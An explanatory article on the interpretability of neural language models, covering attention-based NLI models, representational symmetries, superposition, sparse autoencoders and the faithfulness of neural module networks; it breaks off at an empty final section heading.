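# Why End-to-End Neural Language Models Are Black Boxes, and How the Discreteness of Words Makes Them Harder to Interpret

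## How an end-to-end language model turns words into an answer

A neural language model is a computer program that converts text into numbers, performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations on them, and produces an answer, such as a label for a sentence, a translation, or the next word of a text. Programmers write the model's structure, which contains many adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure that sets the parameters using a large collection of examples. They do not write the rules that lead from text to answer. In end-to-end training, the procedure adjusts all parts of the model together, based on a single error measured at the final output. This method has worked very well, but researchers can read every number in the resulting model and still not know how it reached a given answer. They call such a model a black box. Interpretability research tries to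 explain what happens inside it.

Language models are in one respect harder to interpret than image classifiers. An engineer can brighten a photograph by one per cent and see how an image classifier's output changes. Words come from a finite list with nothing between one entry and the next, so the engineer cannot make a similarly small change to "A boy ate an apple".

A small model is enough to show both difficulties. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) presented one with formulas that fit on a page and about 382,000 parameters, not counting its table of word vectors. *Neural Network Models for Paraphrase Identification, Semantic Textual Similarity, Natural Language Inference* (2018) describes it as one of the earliest models to match up the words of two sentences using attention, a set of learned weights between words.

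### Natural language inference

This model's task is natural language inference (NLI). The input is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the output is one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two cannot both be true, and neutral otherwise. *NLIZE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses the premise "A boy ate an apple" and the hypothesis "A kid ate fruit". A boy is a kid and an apple is fruit, so the label is entailment. The entailment does not hold in reverse, because the kid may not be a boy and the fruit may not be an apple. With the original premise, the hypothesis "A boy ate a Fuji apple" would be neutral, because the premise does not specify the variety of apple.

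The labels come from ordinary judgement rather than formal logic. The model trained on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built from photo captions and described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). About 2,500 online workers saw captions without the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a definitely false caption, since the same dogs cannot do both at once. The corpus has 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, four more people chose a label in addition to the writer's. All five labels matched for 58% of these pairs, and at least three matched for 98%, so the "correct answer" is sometimes a majority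 vote. SNLI is still used as a benchmark, including in *Lost in Inference* (2024), a study of NLI and large language models.

### From words to three probabilities

A token is an entry in the model's fixed vocabulary. In this model, every token is a whole word; newer models also use pieces of words. Each token has an embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents it in the model's input. Parikh and colleagues took ready-made embeddings of 300 numbers from GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words with similar meanings tend to be close together. They multiplied each embedding by a learned matrix to reduce it to 200 numbers. A word missing from the vocabulary gets one of 100 random vectors, so two unknown words can have the same vector.

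The stage that adapts embeddings to the task is the encoder. In the basic version of this model it consists of that one matrix, and the vector for "apple" is the same in every sentence. Call the encoded vectors a_1 to a_5 for "A boy ate an apple" and b_1 to b_4 for "A kid ate fruit". (The real model also puts a "NULL" token in front of each sentence, which the example leaves out.)

Next the model scores every word of one sentence against every word of the other:

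e_ij = F(a_i) · F(b_j)

F is a small neural network with two layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix and sets negative results to zero. The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products, which gives a large score when the vectors point the same way. A function called softmax then turns the scores for word i into positive weights that add up to one, and the weights produce a blend of the other sentence's vectors:

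w_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

β_i = Σ_j w_ij b_j

Suppose "apple" scores 0 against "A", 0 against "kid", 1 against "ate" and 3 against "fruit". The exponentials of these scores are 1, 1, 2.7 and 20.1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.04, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.81. The blend β_5 is then mostly the vector for "fruit", with small contributions from the other three words' vectors. This is called a soft alignment because "apple" is matched to every hypothesis word to some degree. Normalising the same scores in the other direction gives each hypothesis word a blend α_j of premise words.

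A second small network, G, compares each word with its blend:

v_1,i = G([a_i, β_i]) and v_2,j = G([b_j, α_j])

The square brackets mean that the two vectors stand end to end, 400 numbers in all, and G returns 200. If the model registers anywhere that an apple is a kind of fruit, one would expect it here, though nothing in the formula demands it. The model adds up the comparison vectors of each sentence and passes the two sums to a classifier, H, which returns one score per label:

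ŷ = H([Σ_i v_1,i , Σ_j v_2,j])

A last softmax turns the three scores into probabilities, and the largest one decides the label.

Because sums do not depend on order, shuffling the words of either sentence would not change the output. For the premise "A band playing with fans watching" and the hypothesis "A band watches the fans play", the model predicted entailment where the human label was contradiction, although the rival models that took account of order also failed on this pair. Overall, it reached 86.3% accuracy on the SNLI test set, matching the best earlier model, which had 3.4 million parameters. Parikh and colleagues also tried intra-sentence attention, which adds to each word's vector a weighted blend of the words in its own sentence, with a learned adjustment for the distance between words. This raised accuracy to 86.8%.

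### Training from the final error

The parameters start out as random numbers. Training shows the model a pair, reads off the probability p that it gives to the human label, and computes an error:

L = −log p

With p at 0.5 the error is 0.69, and with p at 0.9 it is 0.11. For each parameter θ the procedure then works out the gradient ∂L/∂θ, the rate at which the error would change if that parameter alone changed by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, the standard method, computes these rates from the output end backwards: through H, then G, then the softmax and F, down to the matrix behind the embeddings. Every parameter moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

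θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ

where η sets the size of the step. Parikh and colleagues ran 50 million such steps (with a refinement that adapts η for each parameter), four sentence pairs at a time, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of pairs. The human label is the only instruction in the whole procedure. Nobody tells F that "apple" belongs with "fruit".

The alignment is soft because the gradient can pass only through operations that respond smoothly to small changes. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced soft alignment for translation and presented it as an advantage because the gradient can pass through it and train the aligner along with the rest of the model. A hard alignment, which links each word to exactly one other, would block the gradient. A tiny change in the scores would either leave the chosen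 partner the same or switch it abruptly, and neither gives a useful rate of change.

The choice of input token is still discrete. An embedding is a list of real numbers, and raising the first coordinate of the vector for "apple" by 0.001 changes the error by a definite amount, so a gradient exists. (Parikh and colleagues kept the GloVe vectors fixed and trained only the matrix applied to them, but they could have trained the vectors too.) The token itself is an entry in a list. If "apple" is entry 412, there is no entry 412.001, and entry 413 may be any word because the numbering is arbitrary. The error therefore has no gradient with respect to the choice of token. One can follow the gradient for the embedding instead, but Belinkov and Glass (2018) point out in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that the resulting vector may correspond to no word. The 37,026 distinct words in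 SNLI are isolated points in a 300-dimensional space, and almost all of that space corresponds to no word.

### Pipelines with named parts

Earlier language systems produced intermediate results that a person could read. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes the chains of modules that prepared text before 2018. One module split the text into sentences, another reduced words to their dictionary forms, another tagged each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and a parser built a tree showing which words belong together or depend on others. Engineers wrote many of these modules by hand or trained them separately. Modules also used each other's output. For example, chunking, which groups words into phrases, usually starts from the part-of-speech tags, according to *A Survey of Neural Network Techniques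 for Feature Extraction from Text* (2017).

*Learning to recognize features of valid textual entailments* (MacCartney, Grenager and colleagues, 2006) describes such a pipeline for an earlier yes-or-no version of NLI. One premise in the paper contains the statement that Mitsubishi's new vehicle sales in the US "fell 46 percent in June", and the hypothesis is "Mitsubishi sales rose 46 percent". The parser marks "sales" as the subject of "rose". The alignment module pairs "rose" with "fell" because its designers made it score antonyms as highly as synonyms. The system then computes 28 features, each with a meaning that the designers chose. The aligned antonyms count against entailment, while the matching figure of 46 counts in favour. A simple classifier adds up the weighted features, and here the sum is clearly negative, so the system's answer is that the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

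When this system failed, its builders could often locate the fault. In one case, the number feature wrongly signalled a mismatch between a report of "2.5 million to 3.5 million" AIDS deaths and the hypothesis "Over 2 million people died of AIDS last year" because it did not account for "over". In another, training gave a strongly negative weight to a feature that should have favoured entailment, and MacCartney and colleagues traced this to a single training example.

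But the system got only 59.1% right on a test where guessing gets 50%, and weights that the researchers set by hand did equally well. This figure can't be compared with the 86.3% on SNLI because the data and the number of labels differ. Named features also didn't always make a system easy to follow. Belinkov and Glass, who contrast feature-based systems with end-to-end networks, concede in a footnote that it may not be feasible to determine how important each feature is in some high-dimensional classifiers.

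In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) set out to avoid hand-made features designed for each task. Their network learned internal representations for tagging, chunking and two related tasks, mostly from unlabelled text. Leech and colleagues explain that, at sufficient scale, training all layers jointly tends to work better than training them separately, because credit for an improvement spreads over all the layers at once and they learn better representations together. They add that joint training makes the network less modular, which hinders interpretability.

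### The argument of 2018

In *NLIZE*, published online in August 2018, Liu and colleagues discuss the difficulty with joint training together with the difficulty with words. They observe that many end-to-end language models share three stages: encoding, alignment and classification. In the decomposable attention model, the encoder is the matrix that produces the embeddings, the aligner is F with its softmax, and the classifier is G and H.

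Liu and colleagues conclude that, because these stages are trained jointly, understanding how a prediction came about requires looking at how the intermediate representations and the prediction interact. A part-of-speech tagger can be judged right or wrong separately from the rest of a system because somebody has defined what its output should be. F has no defined output of this kind, and its parameters were set only by what lowered the final error, given what the encoder, G and H were computing at the time.

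Researchers who study image models can adjust the pixels of a picture until some part of the network responds strongly, and then look at the result. Pixel values form a continuous space, and people are good at seeing patterns in images. Liu and colleagues argue that word vectors offer neither advantage, because a point halfway between two word vectors has no clear meaning. *Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper on the same approach, adds that a small change of wording can drastically change the meaning of a sentence. Even replacing a word with its synonym, the obvious substitute for a small pixel adjustment, can change the meaning.

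Joint training is as common in image models as in language models, as Liu and colleagues say, so it cannot explain why language models should be harder to interpret. Discreteness can, because it rules out some methods of investigating a model through its input. It does not by itself make the computation inside the model more obscure, since everything after the embedding step is continuous, as in an image model. Liu and colleagues give both joint training and discreteness as reasons for building their tool, which lets a user edit sentences or attention weights and watch the prediction change, but they do not set out to test either point.

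### Closed boxes and unintelligible ones

People use "black box" for two largely unrelated situations. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), an influential paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to proprietary ones. A proprietary program can be simple. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) gives the example of a system that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. Its owner keeps it closed, but its documentation suggests that it is not too complicated to understand.

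The decomposable attention model, by contrast, has public formulas and training data, and anyone who trains a copy can print all its parameters. Judging by the layer sizes in Parikh and colleagues' paper, the encoder has about 60,000 parameters, F has about 80,000, and G and H have about 120,000 each. For the apple sentence and the fruit sentence, the model computes nine comparison vectors containing 1,800 numbers in total, none of which is labeled. Interpretability researchers usually use "black box" to mean a model like this, whose internal numbers can all be read but don't show a person how it reached its answer.

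The number of elements in a model is only part of what makes it hard to interpret. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes a model as looking opaque when too many elements matter for a person to follow the steps in a reasonable time. But Bowman and colleagues also tested a classifier on SNLI, which scored 78.2%, that had a separate feature for every pair of words, one from each sentence, with the same part of speech. Although it had a very large number of features, a user could look up the weight for "apple" with "fruit" and know what it represented. In G the same knowledge, if it is there, is spread over thousands of parameters that are also used for every other pair of words.

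Watching the training doesn't help much either. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that even designers with full access to the learning process may fail to understand how a network learns. They could store all 50 million steps and still not know why the parameters ended up where they did.

Explanations of a black box therefore need to be checked for faithfulness, which means that they match what the model computed, whether or not people find them convincing. "The model answered entailment because an apple is a kind of fruit" sounds convincing, but it would be unfaithful if the model gave that label to any short hypothesis in general terms. Rudin notes that an "explanation" in machine learning is commonly a second model that reproduces most of the first one's behaviour, and a second model can produce the same answers through a different computation.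 Researchers disagree about whether explanations based on attention weights are faithful, although the weights appear to be a more direct source and Liu and colleagues treat them as the one readable layer in the network.

### What the transformer changed

Since 2017 a design called the transformer has displaced models of this kind. Its central idea resembles the optional intra-sentence attention described by Parikh and colleagues. Each position in a text draws on other positions in the same text, with softmax weights computed from dot products. A layer consists of one round of attention followed by a small feed-forward network at each position, and a large model stacks dozens of layers. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation vector, and a single coordinate of it is called a unit, or neuron.

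A layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds to it. If h_i(0) is the embedding at position i, together with any information about word order that the design puts in at this point, and u_i(l) is everything that layer l contributes there, then after L layers

h_i(L) = h_i(0) + u_i(1) + u_i(2) + … + u_i(L)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer takes the sum so far as input and adds its output to it in the same coordinates.

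A typical language model of this type ends by computing one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. This gives it tens of thousands of possible outputs or more, compared with three for the 2016 classifier. To get an NLI judgement, a user types both sentences and a question, and the model returns the label as text. Every layer mixes encoding and alignment, so no separate part of the network aligns the premise with the hypothesis, and the parts can no longer be labelled even roughly as "encode", "align" and "classify".

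Language models have also grown. Leech and colleagues, who reviewed the literature up to January 2023, put the best systems at billions to trillions of parameters, thousands to millions of times as many as the decomposable attention model has. They also note that developers had stopped publishing basic facts such as the parameter count, so many of these systems are also black boxes because their details are proprietary.

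The 2018 argument rests on features that language models still have. As far as their developers disclose, the large language models of 2026 take in tokens from a fixed vocabulary, pass information between positions by attention, and learn their parameters from gradients that run back from the output through all layers together. Discreteness now plays a larger role. The 2016 model handled discrete words only in its input, but a model that writes its answer must also choose one token at a time, and each chosen token becomes input for the next choice.

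## Why training on the final answer leaves the inner stages undetermined

The error that trains a language model, L = −log p, depends on the model's hidden states only through the output probability p. It is easy to construct two models that give the same probabilities for every input, and therefore have the same error, even though their hidden states are very different.

### Two codes for the same function

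Take a hidden state h with two units and a classifier that multiplies each unit by a weight and adds up the results. In matrix notation the score is

s = w^T h

Now choose any invertible matrix A, which means a matrix whose effect a second matrix, A^-1, can undo. Change the earlier stage so that it outputs Ah, and replace the classifier's weights w^T with w^T A^-1. The new score is

(w^T A^-1)(A h) = w^T h

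The change doesn't alter the score for any possible input, so the error on each example also stays the same, in training and afterwards. It requires no extra layer, because if the earlier stage ends by multiplying by a matrix V, AV can replace V.

With h = (2, 1) and w = (1, −1), the score is 2 − 1 = 1. Let A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which replaces the first unit with the sum of both units and leaves the second unchanged. The state becomes (3, 1), the weights become (1, −2), and the score is still 3 − 2 = 1. For another input, with h = (0, 3), the old weights give 0 − 3 = −3. Its new state is (3, 3), and the new weights give 3 − 6 = −3.

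Each unit now needs a different interpretation. In the old model, unit 1 was 2 for the first input and 0 for the second, so a researcher might have labelled it with a property that only the first input has. In the new model, it is 3 for both. Unit 2 has the same values as before, but it now lowers the score twice as much. Testing the two models' answers could not show which model uses which code.

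The decomposable attention model has this freedom at its first stage. Its encoder is a single matrix that gives each word a vector of 200 numbers, and the networks F and G both begin by multiplying these vectors, or weighted averages of them, by other matrices. If we multiply the encoder's matrix by an invertible 200-by-200 matrix A and build A^-1 into the first matrices of F and G, every alignment weight, comparison vector and label stays the same. A has 40,000 entries, and almost any choice of them makes it invertible. A designer could remove this freedom only by specifying in advance what the encoder must output.

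*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) makes the same point about word embeddings in general. It says a space has a non-privileged basis when nothing in the architecture singles out its coordinates. In such a space, it argues, interpreting directions can make sense, but interpreting individual coordinates does not. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a direction associated with gender, and if A transforms all the vectors, it transforms this difference too. But A can change the angles between vectors. The states (2, 1) and (−1, 2) are at right angles, but A turns them into (3, 1) and (1, 2), which are not. So the function doesn't determine how similar two vectors look either, unless A is a rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles.

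### Where the freedom ends

The argument requires the step after h to be linear. Many layers instead apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which rules out most choices of A. The best-known such function is ReLU, the operation in F and G that sets negative numbers to zero. ReLU turns both (2, 0) and (2, −1) into (2, 0). If we first apply the matrix A from above, the two states become (2, 0) and (1, −1), which ReLU turns into (2, 0) and (1, 0). The next layer now receives two different states where it used to receive the same one. Any matrix that maps (2, 0) to itself also maps (1, 0) to itself, so changing the next weights cannot restore the old function.

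Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which transformations are permitted for several such functions. With ReLU, one can reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. Tripling a unit's value before ReLU triples it afterwards, and dividing the next layer's weights on that unit by three cancels the change. With the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, one can only reorder the units. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, every permitted transformation is a reordering combined with a rescaling, as with ReLU.

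This remaining freedom causes researchers little trouble, because a unit that responds to fruit still does so after it moves from position 5 to position 90 or its output triples. Godfrey and colleagues compared reordering and rescaling with rotation in small image classifiers. They transformed one layer of a trained network, froze everything up to that layer, and retrained the rest for 50 passes through the data. The networks lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. In ResNet-50, a larger image network, they also counted the units that matched a recognisable visual concept before and after rotating the coordinates. Rotation lowered the count where ReLU acted on the units, but not in networks without an activation function at that point.

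A transformer contains both kinds of space. The feed-forward network in each layer applies ReLU or a similar function to each unit separately. The residual stream has no such step, because every component reads from it through one matrix and writes to it through another. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) infer in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that one could put the entire stream in completely different coordinates and adjust the matrices to compensate, without changing the function the model computes.

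Normalisation, which rescales a hidden state before it enters a component, narrows this somewhat. A common version called RMSNorm divides the state by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rotating the state doesn't change that quantity, but applying a general matrix A would. An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. However, one can move the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves RMSNorm. After this rewriting, any rotation gives an equivalent transformer, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), which adds that one can also spread the stream over more units without changing the function. *ARO* (2026) specifies that the embeddings, all the layers and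 the final output step must share the same rotation.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tried this on a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 units. Specifying a rotation in 1,280 dimensions takes 818,560 independent numbers. They picked a rotation at random and multiplied it into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The model's error was about 3.02 beforehand and rose slightly on average, by much less than it varies between models trained from different random starting points.

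They also found that training favours some coordinates, although nothing in the design should cause this. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 units sometimes took extreme values. Such outliers would be very unlikely if features lay in random directions, because each feature would then be spread thinly over all the units. When they trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, the models learned just as well and the stream had no outliers, so the models do not need the favoured coordinates. They tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, a widely used training method that adapts the step size for each parameter separately and therefore depends on the coordinates in which the parameters are written. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this dependence with a model whose parameters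 are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. Plain gradient steps lead to the same model as training without the rotation, whereas Adam leads to a different one. If this explanation is right, some of the structure inside a language model comes from the arithmetic of the training method rather than from language.

### More features than units

Suppose a model represents one feature as the direction (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). This is a distributed code, in which each feature involves both units and each unit takes part in both features. Someone who knew the right rotation could separate the features by placing new axes along the two directions. Leech and colleagues list distributed representation among the reasons large neural networks remain inscrutable, but if it were the only reason, interpreting a hidden state would only require finding better axes.

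That doesn't work if a model represents more features than it has units, because there are then too few axes to go round. Researchers call this superposition. Two units are enough to hold three features. Let the features be "fruit", "negation" and "place name", and give them these directions, which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

fruit = (1, 0), negation = (−0.5, 0.87), place name = (−0.5, −0.87)

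The hidden state is the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. We read a feature back by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only "fruit" is present, the state is (1, 0), the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If "fruit" and "negation" are both present, the state is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The right features show up, but at half strength. If all three are present, their directions cancel, the state is (0, 0), and the readings are all 0, the same as if no features were present.

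How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three appears independently in 5% of inputs, two or more appear together in only about 0.7%, and the scheme nearly always works. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to compress a list of features into fewer units and then recover it through ReLU. When most features were active at once, the networks kept the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the others. When features were rare, the networks stored more of them than there were dimensions and arranged them in regular shapes, including opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the equilateral triangle is the best solution. Networks without ReLU never stored more features than dimensions, because the unwanted −0.5 readings would remain as errors.

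Superposition would explain why single units respond to unrelated things. In the triangle, unit 1 is −0.5 for both a negation and a place name, so a researcher who collected texts on which it takes that value would find a mixture of the two with no common theme. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues report that units in large language models rarely seem to correspond to one clean feature.

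They also caution that it is very unclear how much of their result carries over from small networks to real ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The survey cites work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for all the features, so the existence of such units doesn't prove superposition.

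### Sparse autoencoders

If hidden states are sums of a few directions drawn from a much longer list, one could try to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train for this purpose on the hidden states of a finished language model. It has two stages:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns a hidden state h into a list z of activations, which is usually several times longer than h. The decoder rebuilds the state from z by adding up the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its activation. Each column is a candidate feature direction. Training minimises

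‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second pushes most activations to zero, with a strength λ that the researcher sets. In the triangle example, the state for "negation" alone is (−0.5, 0.87). Because the three directions add up to zero, activations of (c, 1 + c, c) reproduce this state exactly for any c ≥ 0. Their sum is 1 + 3c, so the second term is smallest at c = 0, where only "negation" is active.

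Training penalises the sum of the activations as a smooth substitute for the number of active features. Penalising the number itself would be ideal, but it changes only in jumps and has no useful gradient, which is the same obstacle that rules out hard alignment. Training could lower this penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the decoder's columns to compensate, so researchers usually fix the length of each column at one. A popular alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each state.

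To interpret a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and look for what those texts share, often with a language model's help. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives examples of features for percentage signs and for adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes". Barez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders have recovered millions of features from large models, and that many of these are much closer to a single meaning than individual units are. They also report that, in some cases, changing a feature's activation changed the model's behaviour in the corresponding way.

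It is harder to establish whether the model itself uses these features. A sparse autoencoder's stages also learn together from one error, so its inner code may also depend on chance differences in training. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random seed that sets the initial parameters. They matched the features of the two autoencoders as well as possible and counted a feature as shared if its match pointed in a similar direction in both the encoder and the decoder (a cosine of at least 0.7, or an angle of at most about 45 degrees). For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 features were shared.

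Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an average autoencoder's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight autoencoders. Features found in more of the autoencoders were easier to interpret on average, but unshared features were often interpretable too. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. That description predicted its activity well, although its partner in the second autoencoder pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Overlap was higher for autoencoders trained with the penalty on activations than for TopK autoencoders, and it fell as the number of features grew. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of such features is a useful way to divide up the space of hidden states, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

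In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and examined which features reappeared across runs. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The stable features more often stood for phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings, while the unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The researchers then switched off features of each kind. They switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, and still found a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's next-token predictions.

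This makes the instability less damaging than the 2025 figures suggest, at least for GPT-2. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and because Paulo and Belrose had already found less overlap in larger autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs covered much the same region of the space of hidden states, but with different individual directions. This is the same ambiguity as the one between h and Ah, which the autoencoders were supposed to resolve.

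Autoencoders also differ in how finely they divide concepts. A feature in a small autoencoder often splits into several in a larger one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "bank", which might split usefully into investment banks and river banks, or less usefully into detectors for the bare word in any context. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one includes part of its direction. A feature for words that start with "s" may be active on most of them but inactive on "short", which has its own feature. A researcher who relied on the general feature would miss such cases without any warning. The penalty on active features encourages absorption because it is smaller when one feature is active instead of two.

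Plausible descriptions are weak evidence that a feature matters. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that automatic methods can produce them even for autoencoders trained on transformers with random parameters, which have no learned computation to describe. Barez and colleagues report that better reconstruction with the same number of active features does not reliably improve results in applications. They say a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples of a property, may be more reliable when researchers already know which property they are looking for. Sparse autoencoders are better suited to exploring a model when researchers don't yet know what to look for.

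### Similar features in separate networks

One could object that this freedom is mostly theoretical. If separate runs with different random starting points produce similar features, the task and the architecture must determine much about the inner stages, even though the final error alone does not.

Evidence for this comes from stitching, in which researchers join the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another. Godfrey and colleagues did this with 32 pairs of image classifiers that had the same design but different random starting points. They allowed only the transformations that ReLU permits between the two halves, which are reordering the units and rescaling each by a positive factor. At most layers, stitching lowered accuracy by less than about ten percentage points from 91.3%. Matching units this way could hardly have worked if the two networks had used unrelated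 codes. *Relative Representations* argues that the permitted transformations help explain why networks with different starting points end up with similarly structured representations.

But joining the two halves with a full matrix, which can mix units freely, worked clearly better than only reordering and rescaling the units. Some of what one network had in a single unit was apparently spread over several units in the other. The networks were also small image classifiers with ReLU at the joins, where the freedom is most limited, so the result doesn't automatically carry over to the residual stream of a language model, where the design allows any rotation.

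Barez and colleagues separate two claims about neural networks in general. The weaker claim is that models trained on similar tasks arrive at similar algorithms, possibly in different internal codes. Similar attention patterns, features and circuits (groups of components that together carry out some computation) recur across models of different sizes, which supports this claim. The stronger claim, that the internal representations themselves converge, has less support, and most of that comes from numerical similarity measures that recent studies have found to be fragile.

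The weaker claim is compatible with the reparameterisation argument. Two models that hold h and Ah carry out the same computation on the same information, and would look alike when compared through a suitable matrix. So "undetermined" is too strong if it means that anything could turn up inside a trained model. The evidence of similar features is a good reason to expect that some discoveries about one model will hold for others, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular unit or direction can be identified in a new model without further work. Someone first has to find a mapping between the two models' representations, and Godfrey and colleagues found theirs by training it on labelled images.

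## What happened to models built with readable stages

Some researchers have tried to design models whose stages have a meaning from the start, so that they don't have to search for meanings in a finished network. For example, one part is meant to find the dogs in a photograph and another to count them. If training on the final answer doesn't determine what the inner stages do, assigning a part a job in the design should not be enough to make it do that job. Several groups have measured whether the parts of such models do the jobs they were assigned.

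### Modules named after reasoning steps

A neural module network turns a sentence into a small program and runs the program with learned parts called modules. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The find module should locate every dog, the filter module should keep only the black ones, and the sentence is true if the two counts match. Developers usually train all the modules together on the final answer. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked whether modules trained this way produce the intermediate results a reader of the program would expect.

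Their first test used NLVR2, a dataset of sentences that are each true or false of a pair of photographs. An object detector proposes boxes around the objects, and modules such as find and filter give each box a probability. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should select. The faithfulness score, F1, combines the share of selected boxes that are correct with the share of correct boxes that the module selected. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the proposed boxes didn't always fit the objects. The researchers also supplied a program for every sentence, so parsing errors could not lower the score.

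| Version of the network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying transformer, no modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count module with fewer than 300 parameters | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, with find and filter first trained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Same, and each module sees only its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

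The version with the flexible count module was nearly as accurate as the plain transformer, but its modules mostly did not perform their intended functions. In one example, find gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, and count still returned the correct number, three. This count module received the visual features of the boxes as well as the probabilities, so it could learn to locate the objects itself. The version that only adds up probabilities cannot do this, so the error can fall only if find and filter improve. But it is too crude to count well, because twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object.

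The last row of the table deals with a different route for information, the word vectors. A transformer mixes context into every word's vector, so in "red car" the vector for "car" may also contain information about "red". The find module can then look for red cars directly, which leaves the filter module with nothing to do. In one case, find[llamas] selected no llamas, presumably because the word "eating" had influenced the vector and no llama in the photographs was eating. The researchers prevented this by blanking out the words that a module was not supposed to read. Even so, the best score was only about half the maximum, and it ranged from 0.71 for dogs to 0.05 for safety pins.

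The second test used DROP, a dataset of questions about text passages. Each module spreads probability over the words of the passage, and the faithfulness measure is a penalty that rises as the probability on the correct words falls. Trained on the answers and on programs for 4,000 questions, the network had an answer score of 65.3 and a penalty of 11.2. The researchers then added automatically generated labels for the modules that find numbers and dates. The penalty fell to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly to 65.7. Modules without their own labels also improved. For example, the penalty for the "find" module fell from 13.7 to 7.6.

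The choice of modules also mattered. If no module can pick the largest number, `find` has to pick out the longest touchdown itself when it should return all the touchdowns. In networks trained without programs, adding a module that could answer directly from the passage raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5, but also raised the penalty from 6.9 to 9.5.

Results were mixed on whether modules that do their intended jobs also cope better with new kinds of question. On the photographs, the least faithful version tended to generalise best. On DROP, the researchers trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested them on minimums and "less than". Labels for the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3.

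### Networks that select their own evidence

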